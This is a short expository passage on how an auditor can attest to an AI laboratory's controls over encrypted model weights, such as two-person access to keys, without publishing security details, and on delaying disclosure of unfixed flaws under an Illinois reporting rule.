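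An auditor can attest to a result without publishing how the laboratory achieved it. The attestation might read, "From 1 January to 31 December, no person or program could both read the encrypted weights and change the policy on their key, except for one period of four hours." A customer or regulator learns more from this than from a page about encryption and strong access controls, while an attacker learns little, because anyone planning a theft would already expect to need two people.

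The statement has to specify the rule, the systems the auditor tested, the period and the number of exceptions, since a laboratory could hide a failure by leaving any of these vague. It doesn't need names, products, locations or the number of custodians. If the auditor finds a flaw the laboratory can't fix quickly, the details should stay private until the laboratory has fixed it. In Illinois a company has to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, so it may have to redact the flaw at first and disclose it once it is fixed.
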